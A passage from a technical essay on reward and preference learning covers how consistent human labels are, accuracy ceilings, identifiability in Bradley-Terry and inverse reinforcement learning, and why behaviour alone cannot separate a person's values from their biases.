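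Moral choices can be steadier. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, people gave their own most common answer about 99% of the time on uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones.

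These percentages are not directly comparable with the 68%. On Boerstler and colleagues' measure, coin tosses would score 75% on average after two showings and 59% after twenty. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers will agree about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Reporting how often two answers agree avoids mixing the two measures.

Each repeat should also change the order in which the options appear. Otherwise, a rater who always clicks on the left will give perfectly consistent answers, even though swapping the two responses would reverse them all. Boerstler and colleagues switched the patients' sides and shuffled the order of their features between repeats.

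Rewording a question needs more care, because new wording can change its meaning. The tester should have several people confirm that two versions mean the same thing before treating different answers as inconsistent.

### Calculating the ceiling

Repeat answers put a limit on how accurate any learner can look. Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability r and the opposite answer otherwise. The chance a that two of their answers agree is then

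a = r² + (1 − r)²

which gives

r = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

A learner that knew every usual answer would still match a fresh label only a fraction r of the time. Applied to the repeat answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the formula gives:

| First answer | Same side after three days | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% |
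| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% |

The paper's reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly. That is about 27 points below a perfect score but only about 12 below the ceiling of 85%. However, 75 repeats are too few to estimate the ceiling precisely. The true repeat rate could plausibly lie between 57% and 78%, which would put the overall ceiling between 68% and 87%. The calculation also ignores the fact that people could rate two answers as about the same.

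The formula overestimates the ceiling when some questions are much harder than others. If people always repeat themselves on half the questions and toss a coin on the rest, the repeat rate is 75% and the formula gives a ceiling of 85%, although no learner could exceed 75%. Calculating the ceiling separately for easy and hard questions reduces the error.

*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, uses a version of this calculation for three possible answers. Its annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 83.9%. Because it compares different people, the calculation assumes that every question has one correct answer and treats all disagreement as error. This assumption may be acceptable for judging travel plans, but it is a poor one for contested values.

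### Separating noise from lasting disagreement

Two groups of 100 people could each answer a question with 60 yeses and 40 noes for different reasons. In the first group, 60 people always say yes and 40 always say no. In the second, each person says yes 60% of the time. When asked again, everyone in the first group repeats their earlier answer, but only about 52% of the second group do. A learner that models individuals could predict every answer in the first group but only 60% in the second. The first group has a real conflict that the developer must settle somehow, while people in the second share a weak leaning toward yes.

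*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this distinction. The method uses repeated questions to estimate how often annotators depart from their own usual answers, removes that variation, and compares a classifier's output with each person's usual answers. On one task, detecting toxic comments, models had scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Even a classifier that predicted every majority label would score only 0.73 when the method counted people who consistently disagreed with the majority.

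Average answers can be very stable even when individuals' answers are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studied advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human data into random halves and found reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 between them. The paper notes that these figures are not a ceiling on performance. They also don't rule out an effect of wording, because both halves answered the same question and any bias in its wording would affect both.

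### When a changed answer is the better one

People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so a changed answer is not necessarily a defect. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney questions with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the question. These differences were more common when people found a choice difficult and slightly more common when they took longer over it, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

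The 196 people with the steadiest answers tended to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for shortcuts. They may also have been working out what mattered to them, in which case Keswani and colleagues think an AI should learn from the later answers. We can't tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone, and the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

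Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this view. They think that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to train on that as a weak preference, provided the variation reflects real considerations and not the layout or wording. These are hard to tell apart in practice, since Wu's results suggest that the reasons people give straight after a choice are weak evidence. A better test is to let people deliberate, then repeat, reorder and reword the question. If someone decides on reflection that years on the waiting list matter more than past drinking, and keeps to that through all three checks, the AI should learn from that answer rather than the earlier one.

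## Checking what the data can determine when people's rationality is assumed

Even perfectly stable answers may not determine what someone values. If two reward functions predict exactly the same choices, a tester can't tell them apart by collecting more choices. A tester who assumes a particular model of how people choose can work out which reward functions are indistinguishable before training anything.

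A value is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, apart from differences that don't matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by treating a data source as a function f from reward functions to data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two reward functions produce identical data, and a learner could end up with either. A value is therefore identifiable from that source only if it is the same for all reward functions that produce the same data.

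Bayes' rule shows what happens to everything else. When R₁ and R₂ make the data equally likely, the likelihoods cancel:

P(R₁ | data) / P(R₂ | data) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

A learner that starts out assigning R₁ nine times the probability of R₂ will still do so after a million observations. In the survey example, enough answers would have outweighed any of the three beta priors, but here no amount of data changes the ratio. The prior therefore determines whatever unlimited data leaves open. When data is scarce, even an identifiable value can come mostly from the prior.

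### Comparisons between responses

Comparison data determine Bradley-Terry scores only up to a constant. They determine even less for reward models, because raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant. These constants don't affect which answer an assistant chooses for a given prompt. But if a developer uses the scores to pick the 1,000 best conversations in a dataset, the ranking of answers to different prompts depends on constants that the raters' choices don't determine. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, which offers no basis for comparing a poem with a program.

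Even within one prompt, the data can determine the responses' scores only if comparisons link the responses. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defines identifiability relative to a comparison graph, in which each response is a point and a line joins each compared pair. Unlimited data determines the scores up to one constant if the lines connect every response to every other, directly or through other responses.

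Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 73 pick A. The best fit puts A's score 0.99 above B's. Nobody compares response C with anything, so C doesn't appear in the loss, and a score of 50 for C fits the data as well as −50. A learner that gently pulls all scores towards zero will put A near 0.5, B near −0.5 and C at 0. C then ranks second only because the learner pulls scores towards zero.

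Real reward models don't give each response its own free score. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, a single network has to score every prompt and response, so the classical theory doesn't carry over directly. In a very simple version, the base model represents each response as one number, and training finds a weight to multiply it by. Two base models might represent the three responses like this:

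| Response | Base model 1 | Score | Base model 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1.99 | −1 | −0.99 |

Both reward models fit the 100 choices equally well. The first predicts that 73% of people would prefer C to A, and the second predicts 12%.

If the raters had favoured B by 73 to 27, the weight would have been −0.99 and the first model's score for C would have been −1.99. C's score therefore depends strongly on the data, but the data doesn't identify it, because the base model determines what the weight implies for C. A tester who only reversed the labels would see a large change and could easily conclude that people had decided how good C is.

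Comparing C with A or B closes this gap, but finite data may still not determine the scores. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) cites a 1957 result by Ford that a unique, finite best fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. If C loses every comparison, the data alone give it no finite score, so any finite score comes from the learner, as in the earlier case of unanimous raters.

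Comparing all three pairs also tests the formula itself. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry implies that 88% prefer A to C. If the real figure is 60%, no set of scores fits. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that the log odds must add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. Passing this test doesn't show that the scores reflect people's considered values, because choices driven by a habit, such as always favouring concise answers, can also pass, and the habit can then become part of the reward.

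### Behaviour that is always optimal

IRL narrows down the possible rewards much less than comparisons do. If a person always acts optimally, a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, fits any behaviour. So does a reward that gives one point to the observed action in every state and nothing to any other action. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, a rule of thumb supplied by the learner.

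Less artificial cases are just as ambiguous. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which may mean that it likes B or that it dislikes A.

### Behaviour that is noisily rational

Noise in people's choices makes the problem easier, because how often someone picks the second-best action shows how close it is in value to the best one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains undetermined about the reward. Their agent receives the reward r(s, a) plus a bonus of −λ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The bonus is larger for less likely actions, so the agent spreads its choices instead of always taking the best one. The parameter λ corresponds to 1/β in the noisy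 rationality formula.

Let v(s) be the largest discounted total, bonuses included, that the agent can expect from state s. Its optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp([r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s)] / λ)

where s′ is the next state and E[v(s′)] is its average value after action a. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Someone who watches for long enough learns π. Suppose this observer also knows λ, γ and how actions lead to new states. That still leaves v, and Cao and colleagues prove that any function v will do. To see why, pick any v, use the formula to define r, and add up exp([r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]] / λ) over all the actions. The formula turns each term into π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ), and the probabilities sum to 1, so

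v(s) = λ log [sum of exp([r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]] / λ) over every available action a]

The agent's true value function must satisfy this equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. The chosen v is therefore the true value function for this reward, and π is the optimal policy.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n dimensions of the reward undetermined, one per state. In a grid with 100 squares and four moves, 100 of the 400 dimensions remain undetermined no matter how much behavior we observe.

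The free part, v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], is a form of potential shaping, which adds reward when an agent enters some states and subtracts the same value, suitably discounted, when it leaves them. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) combines this result with earlier work to show that only potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards for situations the agent never reaches are also undetermined.

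### A passenger and two trams

Every hour, a passenger boards one of two trams. The red tram always goes to the park and the blue tram to the office, wherever the passenger boards. From either place, the passenger takes the red tram 73% of the time. The analyst assumes λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

Three different choices of v lead to three rewards. Each has had a constant of 1.31 added to make it easier to read, which doesn't affect the policy:

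| Location and tram | v equal in both places | v 1.11 higher at the park | v 1.11 lower at the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, red | 0.99 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Office, blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Park, red | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Park, blue | 0 | 1.11 | −1.11 |

The first passenger likes red trams and doesn't care about the park. The second likes the park and doesn't care about trams. The third dislikes the park but likes red trams enough to keep going there. All three board the red tram exactly 73% of the time.

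If a is the reward for riding a red tram and b is the reward for an hour that starts at the park, every reward that fits satisfies one equation, apart from an added constant:

a + 0.9b = 0.99

The 0.9 is the discount factor, which appears because the park comes one step after the ride. The data determines this sum and nothing else about a and b.

Standard algorithms would infer different values for this passenger. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly treat v as constant, which in effect assumes that people don't look ahead. These methods would infer that the passenger likes red trams. Adversarial IRL, according to Shehab and colleagues, often selects a reward that depends only on the state, so it would infer that the passenger likes the park. The human data is the same in both cases, so the difference between the inferences is entirely due to learner dependence.

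Data can sometimes show that an assumption like "rewards depend only on the state" is false. If the passenger took the red tram 73% of the time from the office but 60% of the time from the park, no state-only reward would fit, because the two figures imply different values for b. Cao and colleagues give the general test, a set of equations that usually has no solution. The original passenger's choices pass this test, but the passenger may still like only red trams, so passing doesn't prove the assumption.

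### When a second environment helps

Suppose the city swaps the two routes, so that red trams now go to the office. The passenger's choices now determine a − 0.9b. If the passenger's rate of choosing red falls to 27%, then a − 0.9b = −0.99. Combined with the first equation, this gives a = 0 and b = 1.11, so the passenger likes the park. If the rate stays at 73%, then a = 0.99 and b = 0, so the passenger likes red trams.

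Changing the discount factor can also work. A less patient passenger with the same tastes and γ = 0.5 would reveal a + 0.5b on the original routes. A deadline has a similar effect if tastes stay constant. On a passenger's last ride before moving away for good, the choice depends on a alone because it no longer matters where the tram ends up.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, identify the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in how actions lead to future states. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test for this. Let n be the number of states, I the identity matrix, Tᵢ(a) the matrix of transition probabilities between states under action a in environment i, and γᵢ the discount factor used there. The tester places I − γ₁T₁(a)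 next to I − γ₂T₂(a) for each action and stacks the resulting blocks. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, its number of independent columns, is 2n − 1. For the two tram networks the rank is 3, as required.

Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all 100 pairs passed. Two versions of a 100-square grid, in which moves went astray 20% and 40% of the time, also passed. Small differences in how environments work can therefore be enough in principle.

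The test fails when the environment contains something that nobody can influence. Suppose the passenger also loves sunshine. No choice of tram affects the weather, so this love never shows up in the choices, however many tram networks the analyst tries. Rolland and colleagues prove that such a variable prevents full identification no matter how many people the analyst observes. Prices, demand and other people's opinions are often beyond one person's influence in the same way.

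Passing the test is also not enough with finite data. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the person gets a reward of 1 in the second state. In one environment, each step leads to the first state 75% of the time, whatever the person does. In the other, each step leads there 25% of the time, except that one action in one state raises this chance very slightly. That slight difference satisfies the rank condition. But the person has so little control that their behaviour is almost random, and the opposite of their true reward explains it almost as well. An agent trained on this reversed reward does badly in a third environment, where its actions do matter, and falls about 4.8 points short of the best possible total.

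One proposal is to measure how different two environments are by the principal angles between the sets of reward changes that behaviour in each environment can't rule out. Wide angles guarantee that a reward which explains the behaviour in both environments also works in new ones. Analysts usually have to estimate the transition probabilities, so Rolland and colleagues offer a version of their test that allows for estimation error. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an estimation error of 0.01, the second-smallest singular value of the matrix in their test (a measure of how close the matrix is to failing) has to exceed about 0.025.

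An analyst who can choose the environments should pick informative ones. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first collect demonstrations in every available environment, then repeatedly choose the one from which they expect to learn most about the reward. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The method suits a robotics lab, where it is easier to change an object's weight than to get more of an expert's time. It cannot identify parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour in any available environment.

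### Ambiguity that is harmless for one use and harmful for another

Skalse and colleagues compare the rewards that a data source cannot distinguish with the rewards that a given use doesn't need to distinguish. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that match the data lead to the same result in that use. For example, any of the three rewards in the table works for imitating the passenger on today's routes. But the rewards give different results after the swap: the first implies red 73% of the time, the second 27% and the third 95%.

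Their results also cover rewards that depend on what happens after an action, where even more is open. Suppose that when a driver overtakes, 90% of attempts go smoothly and 10% end in a near miss. Behaviour reveals at most the average reward for overtaking, here 1 point:

| Reward if smooth | Reward for a near miss | Average on a dry road (90/10) | Average on an icy road (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|
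| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −8 | 1 | −3 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

A driver who hates near misses and one who enjoys them behave identically on a dry road, but on ice the first should stop overtaking and the second should overtake more. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, rewards that fit the old data perfectly can give that action any average reward. If the new environment contains quite different situations, they write, the result will "mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm".

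Asking the driver directly would help. Skalse and colleagues list what unlimited data of several kinds leaves open in a fixed environment:

| Data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour | Rewards for impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs from the start | Also unreachable events, and potential shaping with equal values at all starting points |
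| Error-free comparisons of every possible stretch | At least the scale of the reward, and impossible events |
| A noisily rational policy | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among possible outcomes |
| A perfectly optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. If people always choose the better option, their choices reveal only how they rank the options, but if they make more mistakes when two options are close in value, the error rate also shows how close they are. This advantage depends entirely on the assumed noise formula being right. The first row also assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour only by what happens in it, which is the partial return model from the previous section.

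Predicting behaviour in a new environment doesn't always require knowing the full reward. Rolland and colleagues show that data from two environments is enough to predict behaviour in a third if observing a person there would add no information about the reward. They tested this in a grid with wind that nobody can control. The reward was never identifiable, but after four people in four different wind patterns, observing a fifth added no information about it. An agent trained on the recovered reward behaved optimally in a wind pattern it had not seen.

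### Choosing a reward when the data cannot

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) say that when several rewards still fit the data, most algorithms return one of them more or less arbitrarily. They recommend using the whole set instead. For each possible decision, the analyst finds the reward in the set that gives the worst result, then chooses the decision whose worst case is least bad. The loss in that case measures how uninformative the data is for making the decision.

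If the analyst assumes that the tram passenger dislikes neither the park nor red trams, then b, the passenger's liking for the park, lies between 0 and 1.11. The robust estimate of b is the midpoint, 0.55, which can be wrong by at most 0.55. Without the assumption, b could be any number, so the possible error would have no limit. Lazzati and Metelli likewise restrict all rewards to between 0 and 1. The robust estimate therefore still depends on a prior, but that prior consists of stated limits on all rewards instead of a hidden preference for one.

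Another approach is to add assumptions until only one reward is left. Rolland and colleagues did this for a model of a company that decides how much to invest but cannot control its productivity. With 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. They could identify the reward exactly once they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, existing capital and new investment. The true reward in their simulation was such a sum, but nobody could know that about a real person's reward.

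Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time and are ambiguous at every step. They prove that one of their methods finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes of reward. It works backwards from the end of the observed period, extending each stretch of time for as long as a single reward can explain it, then starting a new one. Another method assumes that a few features explain all the rewards and searches for the smallest such set, which amounts to minimising the rank of a matrix. This is hard to compute exactly, so they use an approximation.

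These assumptions are priors. If someone's tastes drift back and forth in a way that one constant reward could also explain, the first method will infer that their tastes never changed. That may be the sensible guess, but it comes from the analyst's assumption rather than the person's behavior. The advantage of these assumptions over the built-in preferences of standard algorithms is that a tester can see them, replace them and check whether the answer changes.

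### Running the check

The tester first specifies the kind of data, the assumed model of choice and the value in question, then describes the set of rewards that would fit unlimited data of that kind. For comparisons, this means finding which responses the comparisons link. The difference in reward between two linked responses to the same prompt is identifiable, but differences between separate groups of linked responses are not. For noisily rational behaviour in a small environment, the formula from Cao and colleagues gives the set of rewards directly.

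The next step is to find the largest and smallest number that the value in question can take within this set. If they are equal, enough data will determine the value. If they differ, the learner's prior determines where in the range the answer falls. For the tram passenger, assuming again that a and b are not negative, the ranges are:

| Value in question | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the red tram on today's routes | 73% | 73% |
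| Chance of taking it on the last ride before moving away | 50% | 73% |
| Chance of taking it after the routes swap | 27% | 73% |
| Reward for an hour at the park | 0 | 1.11 |

Only the first row is a finding about the passenger alone. If an algorithm reported a park reward of exactly 1.11, some of that precision would come from the algorithm rather than the data, and another year of rides on the same routes would not change that. A few months of rides on the swapped routes would narrow all the other ranges, but the answers would still hold only for the assumed λ and γ, just as the driver's inferred lane preference depended on the assumed β.

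## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationality

The ranges for the tram passenger held only under an assumed model of how the passenger chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an analyst cannot learn both such a model and a person's values from behaviour alone. Observing the person in new environments doesn't fix this, because the proof already assumes that the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation.

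### Planners and decompositions

A planner is a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It describes everything about how a person turns wants into actions, including skill, mistakes and biases. Noisy rationality with a given β is one example. A decomposition of a policy π is a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

Suppose a woman sets an alarm every evening to go for an early run, and every morning switches it off and goes back to sleep. Most people would say she wants to run but gives in to a warm bed. One way to split this behaviour into values and a planner makes a run worth 6 points, felt later in the day, and extra sleep worth 4, felt at once. The planner halves any reward that isn't immediate, and doesn't account for her weighing the rewards differently in the morning. In the evening both rewards are in the future, so the run counts for 3 and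 the sleep for 2, and she sets the alarm. In the morning the sleep counts for its full 4 and the run still for 3, so she stays in bed.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward it receives.

They call this proof trivial, but it means that the woman's behaviour rules out no values at all. The same point appears in Bayes' rule, where the likelihood of a policy given a reward is

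P(π | R) = sum of P(π | R, p) × P(p) over every planner p

The analyst can't calculate this without P(p), the prior probability of each planner, and behaviour doesn't provide it.

The next table gives five decompositions of the woman's routine. Armstrong and Mindermann call the three in the middle degenerate.

| Decomposition | What she values | How she chooses | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
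|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | Run 6, extra sleep 4 | Halves later rewards | Get her out of bed |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Follows her routine regardless of reward | Anything |
| Greedy planner | 1 point for setting the alarm, 1 for switching it off | Takes the highest immediate reward | Keep the routine going |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 point for each of these | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Leave the alarm unset, and get her up if it rings |
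| Sensible pair, negated | Run −6, extra sleep −4 | Flips the sign of every reward, then halves later ones | Keep her in bed |

All five predict the same behaviour. The last one does so because the negated planner −p treats any reward as p would treat its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Measuring data dependence doesn't settle which decomposition is right either. If the woman started getting up, the greedy decomposition would switch its point to getting up, while the indifferent one would stay at zero, a clear case of prior dominance. But the sensible pair and its negation would change by the same amount in opposite directions, so a tester who looked only at the size of the change could not tell them apart.

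### How much a wrong guess can cost

The regret of an AI's plan q under a reward R is the best total anyone could achieve under R minus the total that q achieves. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a lower bound on regret for agents whose reward signal might be wrong in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to an AI that knows someone's behaviour but nothing about their planner:

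max over R of Reg(q, R) ≥ ½ × max over q′ and R of Reg(q′, R)

Whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward that fits the evidence is at least half the highest regret that any plan could have under any reward.

The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. The best plan under R is the worst under −R, so q's regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst totals under R. At least one must therefore be half the gap or more. For example, an assistant that gets the woman up for her run has a regret of 0 if the sensible pair is right and 2 if its negation is right. Letting her sleep reverses these numbers. Tossing a coin to choose between the two actions gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case regret any plan can achieve.

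This bound describes the worst case but not its probability. An analyst with good reason to think the negated reward is improbable could mostly ignore the bound.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length.

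The argument starts from the shortest decomposition, whatever it is. One short command, "apply the planner to the reward", turns that decomposition into the policy. A few more commands turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for instance "ignore the reward and follow this policy". Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest decomposition, where c is the total length of these commands.

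Negation takes little extra code for a similar reason. A programmer only has to replace "choose the highest" with "choose the lowest" and flip the signs of the rewards. If this adds three bits, the prior makes the sensible pair eight times as likely as its negation. If these are the only two candidates, there is then an 11% chance that the woman's values are reversed, however much of her behaviour we observe.

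*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that such ties don't matter for prediction. But an assistant has to act on the reward it infers, and here the two rewards would lead it to take opposite actions.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is intuitively small, but there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. Someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-character program and every alternative an enormously long one. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like.

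The last premise is that sensible decompositions are much longer than degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and give three arguments for it:

- A sensible planner has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details.
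- Judgements about rationality vary between cultures and between individuals. Some people even change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A decomposition therefore contains information about whoever made it, on top of the behaviour itself.
- People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to values.

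These arguments are weaker than the rest. They show that a sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might represent something like wants and plans. In that case the sensible pair could be the shortest. Even then, its negation would be only slightly longer, so the problem of reversed values doesn't depend on the conjecture.

| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
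|---|---|---|
| Any reward fits any behaviour | Theorem | Any function can be a planner |
| Some reward gives at least half the maximum regret | Theorem | Every reward in the allowed range is possible |
| Degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair | Theorem once c is fixed; semi-formal for "reasonable" languages | The language |
| A pair and its negation are about equally long | The same | The language |
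| Sensible pairs are much longer than degenerate ones | Conjecture | Human judgement about what is sensible |

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude it either, because a reward of zero is as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures of them, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

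### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs normative assumptions, assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot justify. One example is "People usually do better at getting what they want than at avoiding it." Most people would accept this at once, and it rules out the negated pair. But the negated pair fits the behaviour perfectly, so the assumption adds information that the behaviour does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of the philosopher David Hume's point that a description of what is cannot settle what ought to be.

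A normative assumption is therefore part of the learner's prior, even when it is obviously reasonable. Several research programmes try to rely on weaker assumptions than noisy rationality, and they differ mainly in which assumptions they keep.

### Learning people's biases from data

One idea is to have a neural network learn the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested it on 12 kinds of simulated agent moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, some gave in to temptation, and half of them also chose noisily. The learner saw 8,000 demonstrations, inferred the rewards and then planned a route using them. The researchers scored each route by how much of the possible true reward it collected:

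| How the learner got its planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the agent was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that the agent was noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks in which the rewards were known | 89.5% |
| Started from an optimal planner, then learned planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with extra information or assumptions. One successful method needed the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, and the other assumed that the agent was close to optimal. Both also assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different tasks.

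The last row of the table shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. With an optimal agent, the learner that started from scratch inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it predicted 72.4% of actions on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from an optimal planner. Its rewards scored exactly 2.6% with all 12 kinds of agent, which suggests that they didn't depend on the demonstrations and that the network modelled the behaviour entirely through the planner.

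For optimal agents, the two successful learners, which used neural planners, scored about 87% and 88%, while an exact planning model scored 98.1%. Better networks should narrow this gap, but they would still need one of the assumptions.

### Modelling specific biases

An analyst can instead write particular biases into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 versus 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 versus 3.23). Someone who discounts this way can therefore plan to wait for the $110, then abandon the plan and take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

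In one of their examples, someone eats at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, reaching the cafe by a long detour that doesn't pass the donut store. A model without inconsistent discounting infers that this person prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. Their model, which allows for temptation, gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe.

The 59% probability depends on the priors, and it rises if the analyst considers very noisy choices less likely to begin with. Evans and colleagues checked the inference against human judgement, and 54% of 50 people also thought that the person preferred the cafe. With a margin of error of seven points, that result is consistent with an even split. The comparison also tests whether the model agrees with observers, who may be wrong about the person.

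Researchers continue to add biases to such models. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for example, adds biases that come from limited attention. But the analyst still has to decide which biases are possible and how likely each one is. Even choosing the right type of bias may not be enough. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026), an economics paper, points out that three models of imperfect choice generally allow several explanations of the same data, even when the analyst sees a choice from every possible menu.

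### Asking people or looking inside the brain

The woman with the alarm could say that she wishes she went running. This is useful evidence, but speaking is also behaviour, so a planner has to account for it too. Under the negated pair, she both says and does the opposite of what she wants. The analyst can learn from her words only by assuming that she is fairly honest and knows what she wants.

Knowing how someone reaches a decision can also distinguish between explanations that fit their behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and be relying on the odds that he doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he does.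 Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand.

Reading Alice's algorithm would settle the question only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. In one version, she estimates this chance from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The parts of a brain don't come with such labels. In a comment to Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would make the same objection to a complete model of the brain. Such a model would help only if we also had a function that turns a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases, and choosing that function requires normative assumptions.

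### Using the assumptions people share

People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Since Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions beyond simplicity. An AI could learn these assumptions by asking many people to interpret the same behaviour.

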